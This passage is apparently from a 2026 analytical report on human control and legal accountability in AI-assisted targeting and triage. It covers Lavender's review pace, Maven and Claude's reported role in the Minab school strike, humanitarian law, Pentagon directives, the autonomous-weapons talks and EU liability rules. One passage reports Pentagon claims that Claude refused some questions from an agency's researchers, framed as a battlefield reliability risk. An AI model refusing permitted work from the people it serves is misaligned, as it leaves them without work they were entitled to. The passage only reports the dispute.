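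The six officers and the Israeli military contradict each other on whether Lavender identifies suspected fighters. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems. Accounts from six officers with direct experience are better evidence than a single leak, but all of them reached the public through the same journalist, and Fortune could not verify them.

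### Twenty seconds for each name

If the reported figures are right, the total time needed to review the list is:

hours = names × seconds per name / 3,600 = 37,000 × 20 / 3,600 ≈ 206

One person working 40 hours a week could approve the whole list in just over five weeks. Longer reviews would have needed far more staff or a much shorter list.

| Time for each name | Total hours | Time for a team of 20, working 40 hours a week |
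|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | Just over one day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | About four weeks |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | About 46 weeks |

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name gets through 180 names an hour. If 10% of the entries are wrong, 18 of those 180 people do not belong on the list, and the full list contains 3,700 such people. Checking that each person is male can catch only the women among them. Even if half of the mistaken entries were women, which is unlikely for a list of suspected fighters, the check would miss 1,850 wrongly marked men.

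These totals are extrapolated from the reported pace and do not measure how much work the army did. Only one officer gave the 20-second figure, other officers may have taken longer, and the army may not have reviewed all 37,000 names for attack. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of mistaken killings.

The reported error rate also has problems. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and found that 90% were accurate. That seems to be the share of marked people who were operatives. If it was the share of all Gazans whom the program classified correctly, people marked by mistake could easily outnumber those marked correctly, because most people in Gaza were not fighters. The unit was also evaluating a tool it wanted to use, and its result depends on whom it counted as an operative.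 Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

Douer and Meyer's formula would give an officer who approves every man on the list a share of responsibility close to zero. He has the authority to refuse but lacks the information that would give him a reason to. In 2021, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit published a book under a pen name in which he complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. A 20-second review removes most of that bottleneck, but it also leaves the officer little chance to notice a mistake.

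### From detection to approval in the Maven Smart System

The United States launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. Palantir's Maven Smart System now covers much more of the targeting process. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes a program that combines more than 150 kinds of data. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven comes between the initial intelligence and the later stages of review.

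Targeting begins with a detection, such as a vehicle in a satellite image. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has demonstrated how a user turns a detection into a possible target and moves it into a workflow for military leaders to consider. He said people used to do this by hand across eight or nine systems, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets itself and help staff decide how to attack them, including which munitions to use and how much fuel an aircraft needs. Senior US officials confirmed that the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

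Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, said publicly that US Central Command had built a system that could attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. If one officer approved all of them without a break, they would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers working 12 hours a day could spend about 14 minutes on each target. That may be enough for a target that others have already examined for days, but not for one that first appeared that morning.

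Maven also shortens the earlier stages. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that staff in past conflicts had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. Some of the time saved had gone to clerical work, such as copying data between programs, but those hours had also given people a chance to notice entries that looked odd.

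### What Claude is reported to have done

Maven draws on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its technology. Reports differ on Claude's role in Iran. Lyngaas's unnamed sources said that AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Albergotti describes a narrower role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents, and thinks language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets, but does not distinguish Claude's contribution from Maven's.

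The difference between summarising and flagging may be smaller than it sounds. If a model reduces a 50-page file to five lines and leaves out a remark about a playground, a commander who reads only the summary will not know about the playground. A summary can therefore influence an attack without recommending anything. None of these reports describes a specific summary or recommendation that Claude produced, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude's output affected any one strike.

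### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Bloomberg puts the number of dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media reports of at least 168 dead children, while Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a total from Iranian officials of 168 to 180 dead, including teachers and parents. In March, a journalist critical of the Iranian government told Fox News that no independent source had confirmed the Iranian totals. A UN fact-finding mission later examined the strike, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also gives more than 150 dead in its account of the mission's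 report.

Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. According to Bloomberg's sources, an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

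In March, The New York Times (2026), Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) each reported, mostly from unnamed sources, that outdated data or an error on the target list had probably caused the strike. Officials who later spoke to Bloomberg about the internal investigation described a series of preventable failures. The government had demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine, if not compulsory. A review would have included mapping the civilians around the site, but Bloomberg notes that even this might not have exposed the error.

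The officials said that some Centcom staff had also relied too much on Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and nobody has explained why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account of the warnings from three CNN sources. They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

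These accounts suggest different kinds of failure. If the software gave no warning and the staff expected one, they trusted it too much. If they carried on despite repeated warnings, they trusted it too little or cared more about the schedule. Both accounts may be true, because the alerts may have been in a different program from the one the Centcom staff relied on, or different people may have seen them. Adding a warning could fix the first problem but would do little about people who already ignore warnings.

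### What is known about AI's part in the strike

Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed humans rather than AI. They said the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing old and new images they would have had little reason to doubt the entry. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have requested a detailed software comparison of satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

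Six months later, Bloomberg's sources had more direct knowledge and described a larger role for AI. They said staff entered the misclassified site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. On this account, people made the original error, but the software may have helped move the school up the list. That ranking could have mattered because an old entry does harm only if someone attacks the site.

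Küsters and Conradie go further in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (2026), writing in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the school as a target. Later reporting does not support this, since the military had classified the site as a base years before. One of the two sources they cite is a *Guardian* article about how AI "got the blame" for the bombing. Claude may have summarised something about the site or affected its ranking, but nobody has published evidence for that.

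| Claim about Minab | Basis | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The building was visibly a school | Satellite images and unnamed officials | Well established |
| The targeting database was out of date | Unnamed officials, in several independent reports | Probable |
| Maven processed the site before the strike | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg | Plausible, without published records |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg | Plausible, without published records |
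| Officials ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources, to CNN | Plausible, without published records |
| Palantir's software was not at fault | Company statement | Nobody outside has checked it |
| Claude identified the school | Think-tank paper | Unsupported |

### Control was already spread over many people

Long before Maven, no single person controlled an attack like this one. Bloomberg lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who prepare targets), lawyers, commanders and launch crews among those who traditionally took part. Summers adds that under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully attack a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful attack may still be unwise, for instance if it causes the armed forces to lose the support of a community that had been giving them intelligence.

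Dividing the work in this way can make mistakes less likely. Suppose four people check a target independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing that it has become a school. The chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if all four look only at the same database entry, and it doesn't record the change, all four will miss it. The sailors who launched the missiles could not have known what the analyst had written in 2019. A lawyer who asked whether a Revolutionary Guard facility was a lawful target would have got a correct answer without learning that the site had become a school.

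It would therefore be misleading to assume that, before Maven, one well-informed commander weighed each attack. Maven changes the scale of targeting, since it can handle a thousand targets as easily as ten. It may also change what people think their job is. An analyst who believes that Maven checks the age of the data has less reason to check it, just as a pilot assumes that somebody else has checked the map.

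Palantir's work with the military illustrates how two organisations can each leave a task to the other. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often expect more of such software than the contract promises. Staff could then believe that the software was checking the data when the company could truthfully say that this was not its job. In that case, the tracing condition for meaningful human control fails, because the people relying on the system do not understand what it can do.

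### The claimed benefits for civilians

Supporters of AI targeting can cite Minab in its favour. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than analysts can. Comparing satellite images over time would have revealed the new walls, and a simple internet search could have found the school. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

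This benefit is plausible and does not require the software to choose targets. A program that only looks for reasons to remove a place from the target list can spare civilians without endangering others, except where staff stop checking because they rely on it. But the evidence comes from one unnamed person, who did not say how many of the anomalies were real errors. Summers similarly wants armies to use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight too.

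Küsters and Conradie accept that, under different controls, AI could make attacks more precise and so reduce civilian deaths, but they find no evidence that this is happening. RUSI takes a similar view of Gaza, where it thinks the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

A lower error rate also does not always mean fewer errors. If an army attacks 100 targets a day and 5% are mistakes, it makes five mistakes a day. If software cuts the rate to 2% but lets the army attack 1,000 targets a day, the army makes 20. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war, more than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the two wars had different enemies and aims. Supporters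 could reply that a faster campaign may end sooner and kill fewer people overall. To test that, researchers would need counts of civilian deaths for whole campaigns with and without the software, and no army has published such a comparison.

### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. Nadibaidze reports that Frank Whitworth, when he headed the intelligence agency that ran Maven, called it "a tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. These are official statements, and no published evidence shows that Maven has launched an attack by itself.

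On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab attack supports their view, whichever account of the software is right. People approved the attack, but the most important fact about the building did not influence them. The tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant facts, was therefore not met even though humans made the decision.

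Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti that people risk relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". His warning carries some weight because he has more reason than most to defend the technology. Nadibaidze argues that analysts and operators need enough time and space to consider what a system may do in a particular situation. An official who says that a human decided should therefore be able to say how long that person had, what they saw and how often people in the same position refuse.

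### When nobody can find out what happened

Those facts are hard to recover if nobody records them. Hehir writes that the Pentagon, asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Her article is a second-hand source, and she argues for binding rules on such weapons. If the reply is accurate, though, investigators face a problem before they reach any philosophical gap in responsibility, because they cannot judge whether an officer relied too much on software without knowing whether he used any.

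Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab attack would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. For that, they need to know which version of the data the software used, what it displayed and which warnings people dismissed. They also need to look beyond the last person who approved the attack. If hundreds of other entries in the same database were equally old, the deaths at Minab are of the kind that Crawford attributes to an army's rules and procedures, and punishing one analyst would not correct the other entries.

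Even a thorough investigation does little for accountability if its findings stay secret. In March, Hegseth announced a formal inquiry under a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth. Some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources, yet Associated Press (2026) found no final public account more than 120 days later. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called in March for reform and accountability, arguing that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports.

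In October, officials said that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of its completion. But the 30 days may never begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying a report in *The Atlantic*, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

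## Who answers in law: rules, liability and unsettled duties

A court can hold a person or government to account for a mistaken strike only under a rule that bound them at the time, even if the Pentagon publishes everything it knows about the strike. Treaties bind the states that join them. Customary law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, binds almost all states. Criminal law binds individuals. A defence department's directive binds only its own staff, and the department can waive or rewrite it. A company's limits on the use of its software bind only the customers who accept them.

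### Duties before an attack

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its central duties also bind them as customary law.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to treat them as one. The delivery driver was not taking part in the fighting, even if his movements resembled a courier's.

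The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It protects people near a lawful target, such as passengers in a fighter's car. The driver was himself the target, so a commander could not defend his death as a proportionate side effect.

The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Using software does not transfer this duty to the software or its maker. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, but that a weapon's operator may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. An operator who does not know the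 target in advance will find it hard to verify.

None of these duties sets a numerical threshold. The Protocol does not define how much doubt requires an army to treat a person as a civilian, so a 90% confidence score cannot settle whether it must. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew defending a ship against a missile may have only seconds. An army that has followed a driver for a week has time to find out where he works, and if it allows only 20 seconds for a check because it wants to attack more targets, it has created the time pressure itself. It is unsettled how far an army may rely on a pace it set itself when arguing that further checks were not feasible.

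### The driver's death in court

Suppose software flagged the driver as a fighter, an analyst approved the attack after 20 seconds without opening the file, and a commander had set that pace.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must prove intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have held that a person knows a consequence will follow only if it is virtually certain. The analyst believed the driver was a fighter, and an honest mistake of this kind defeats the charge even if a careful analyst would not have made it.

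The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, it held that recklessness was enough but negligence was not. The outcome for the analyst therefore depends on what he was thinking and on which court tries him.

| The analyst's state of mind | ICC's standard | Yugoslavia tribunal's standard | Duty of precaution |
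|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the man was a civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Breached |
| Thought he might well be a civilian, and approved anyway | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably breached |
| Never opened the file or considered a mistake | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Breached if a check was feasible |
| Checked everything he reasonably could | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably met |

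The third row is awkward because a system that discourages people from thinking about errors also makes their crimes harder to prove. An analyst who opens the file and notices a delivery uniform takes on a legal risk that a colleague avoids by not looking.

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a commander for crimes that his forces committed. Under the Rome Statute, he must have had effective control over them, must have known or should have known about the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an analyst who lacked intent did not commit one. Software cannot count as the subordinate who did, because it is not a person and the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

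A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with his own decision. Suppose that he approves attacks on 100 people from a list that he knows to be 10% wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are fighters is:

chance = 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

The commander can be practically certain that some of the people named are civilians, but cannot tell which. The prosecutor could argue that this certainty meets even the ICC's strict standard of knowledge. The defence could answer that he aimed only at fighters, and that the crime requires intent to make civilians the object of the attack. International courts have not settled the question. The prosecutor's argument is much weaker if the commander approves one name at a time, because each approval then carries only a 10% risk that the person is a civilian.

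Military discipline has a lower threshold. An American service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect alone, so the army could punish the analyst for not opening the file, much as it punished personnel after Kunduz without bringing criminal charges. The army can also punish the most junior person involved and no one else.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders and even if no individual is found guilty. It owes full reparation if it breaches its obligations. It could not defend itself by saying that nobody understood the software, but it could still argue that it committed no breach because its forces took every feasible precaution. The evidence for or against that argument is usually in the state's own files.

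Even a strong claim against a state may have no court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts generally treat foreign governments as immune for military acts. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the UN mission's finding on the Minab strike has no obvious route to trial. Governments sometimes pay victims' families without admitting liability, which helps the families but doesn't answer their questions.

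The software's maker is even harder to hold legally responsible. The Rome Statute covers those who assist a crime only if they meant to facilitate it, and a company that sells a general targeting program has no such purpose. American courts also allow contractors a defence for military equipment built to government-approved specifications.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

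The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often read this phrase that way. It sets out a process by which senior officials may approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, who ran the nine-country experiment on automation bias with Kahn and was a Pentagon official in 2023, told reporters that these senior reviewers make the final decision, according to Breaking Defense. This process would make no sense if the directive prohibited every attack that a person had not individually approved. A commander can exercise the required judgment earlier, by deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against which type of target.

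The directive is flexible because a ship's defences against a salvo of missiles and a drone looking for one man in a town need different kinds of supervision, and a rule that fits both would have to be vague. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. An investigator would have no standard for showing that an officer had used too little judgment.

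The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets appears to fall outside it, even though it can influence an attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions, whose meaning is disputed.

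In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue a revised directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. This definition fits a human on the loop better than a human in the loop. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI. It does not mention accountability for mistaken attacks or give anyone a right to sue.

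Congress may define what human judgment requires. A Senate bill described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, a ban that could also cover decision support. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text does not explain what that judgment would look like. Neither provision imposes a duty unless Congress enacts it.

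The Pentagon's responsible AI tenets have less force than the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from four projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, so the survey does not prove widespread neglect. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

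US allies word their policies differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain's policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", which is no more precise than the American phrase. Two allies could therefore attack the same target under different policies but owe the same legal duties to people nearby.

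### The 2026 weapons conference

A treaty could replace these national formulas with a common rule. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

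Before the conference began, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to turn those elements into a binding protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty is still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

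| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| ICRC | A binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest |
| Supporters of a treaty | Binding prohibitions and restrictions, negotiated to a deadline |
| United States | Existing law is enough, supplemented by national policy and voluntary good practice |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to control its weapons |

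The American and Russian entries state positions that both governments had held for years before the conference. They reach the same conclusion in different ways. The United States has promoted non-binding commitments on military AI and argued that autonomy could spare civilians. Russia has rejected "meaningful human control" as a legal concept and warned that such terms politicise the discussion.

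Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A month earlier, 163 had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, as states did with the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons. This would probably produce stricter rules, but the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join.

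Even a binding protocol might not have protected the driver, because the debate concerns autonomous weapons and an analyst approved this attack. If the definition of an autonomous weapon depends only on whether someone intervened, an army could avoid the rules by adding a two-second approval step. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring the approver to have enough time and information to refuse.

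There is a case for leaving decision support out of the instrument. The same software may list targets, plan fuel deliveries and draw maps, and a definition broad enough to cover it might also cover a spreadsheet. Inspectors would struggle to verify how long analysts spend on each name, and a wider scope would give reluctant states another reason to refuse. But without decision support, the instrument would not cover the kind of system reporters have described in Gaza and Iran, though humanitarian law would still apply to those attacks. Additional Protocol I requires its members to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful, but states have not settled whether a program that only recommends targets needs such a review.

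### Limits written into a contract

While governments argued about binding rules, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to set limits through its contract with the Pentagon. It signed the $200 million contract in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

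The talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations allowed the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, a federal court in California rejected the first, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November.

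The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the other covers the risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The appeals court held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Neither law regulates when a weapon may attack by itself.

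The Pentagon's best argument was about reliability, since soldiers might die if a model refused during a battle. Steptoe describes evidence that Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But a supplier has good reason to refuse to sell its product for a use it doubts is safe, and "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit where the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled.

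Contractual limits would have been a poor substitute for law in any case, because the driver's family could not have enforced them and the Pentagon could have bought from a rival that asked for none. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would also have left the military free to use Claude in decision support. The June memorandum makes technical limits harder to keep because it orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on.

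### One wrong triage category

Suppose the robot at the chemical plant misreads the injured woman's breathing and the software marks her yellow instead of red. The paramedic in charge accepts the category, the last ambulance leaves with someone else, and she dies. Her family has legal options that the driver's family lacks, because rescuers owe duties to the people they treat and ordinary courts can enforce them. The details depend on the country, and English law is a useful example.

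To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that the paramedic owed the woman a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused her death. Courts compare him with a reasonable professional in the same emergency. He was not negligent if responsible paramedics would have accepted the category in the time available and their practice withstands logical scrutiny. If he could hear her gasping and still accepted it, he was probably negligent. The standard may change as the software improves, and a paramedic may one day be negligent for overruling a program that colleagues have good reason to trust. There is little case law on when that would apply.

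The family must also prove causation. Suppose the woman was certain to die without the ambulance and had a 40% chance of surviving with it. The family must show that she would more likely than not have lived, so their claim for her death fails, even though the error took away her only chance. If her chance had been 60%, they could recover full compensation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery, whereas French courts can award a share of the damages for a lost chance. The English rule is especially harsh in triage, since the patients who most need a correct category often have the lowest chance of survival.

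An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, but this liability, like command responsibility, depends on someone else's wrongdoing. If the paramedic acted reasonably, the agency is not liable for his actions, and it is not liable in this way for the software, which is not its employee. The agency can still be liable for its own negligence, for example if it bought a robot without testing it in dust or told one paramedic to check 30 casualties in a minute. Unlike command responsibility, this claim requires no proof of intent. But English courts are cautious about judging how a public service divides scarce resources, and many American states protect emergency responders unless they were grossly negligent.

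Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly includes software, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Robots already in service by that date remain under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

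The woman's family would still have to prove a defect, her death and the link between them. A missed reading alone does not prove a defect, since no sensor is perfect and the manufacturer may have warned that dust affects it. But the revised directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence.

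Even a successful claim against the manufacturer would not oblige the agency to explain why it relied on the robot.

### Europe's rules for triage software

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients, classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances. The software at the plant would therefore be high-risk even if a paramedic approved every category. A system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A drone that only maps where people are lying might be exempt, but a system that ranks casualties almost certainly would not be.

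Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not require a person to approve each case, and the Act's requirement that two people verify a result covers only remote biometric identification. But the Act goes further than the American directive, because it covers software that only recommends and makes the organisation responsible for equipping the overseer. Giving one untrained officer a minute for 30 casualties would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

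When an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that seriously affects someone, the Act also gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role. This comes close to making moral accountability a legal duty. It is less clear whether relatives could use the right after a patient's death.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including emergency triage. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. So for almost a year, the revised liability rules will cover new triage software but the oversight duty will not. A family suing in that period could not ask a court to presume a defect because the oversight duty was breached, though a breach of the existing safety rules for medical devices might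 support the same presumption.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its duty of human oversight, the most detailed in Europe, therefore applies to a program that ranks injured people at a chemical plant but not to one that ranks people for attack. If a rescue agency adopts software first developed for an army, the Act covers the civilian use.

The exclusion also covers purely military triage, such as a system that uses drones to sort wounded soldiers. The First Geneva Convention of 1949, which binds every state, still applies there. It allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which armed forces treat the wounded, including wounded enemies. An army that set its triage software to favour its own soldiers would breach that rule, even if a medic approved each decision.

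## Design measures that keep people accountable

The EU's AI Act lists what overseers of high-risk software must be able to do, but it does not define effective oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the Act as not requiring a person to be present as long as someone can override the system. A stop button might appear to meet that duty even if nobody has time to press it. Whether people can answer for a machine's output depends on practical choices, such as what the screen shows, how many cases each person reviews and what the log records.

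### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can reliably reduce it only under four conditions.

| Condition | What the person needs | How a medic or analyst could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that changes the outcome | The medic's override arrives after the ambulance has left |
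| Access to knowledge | Enough knowledge of the danger and of how to avert it | The analyst sees a confidence score but cannot open the file behind it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The medic has been awake for 30 hours |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm | The analyst's promotion depends on how many targets he approves |

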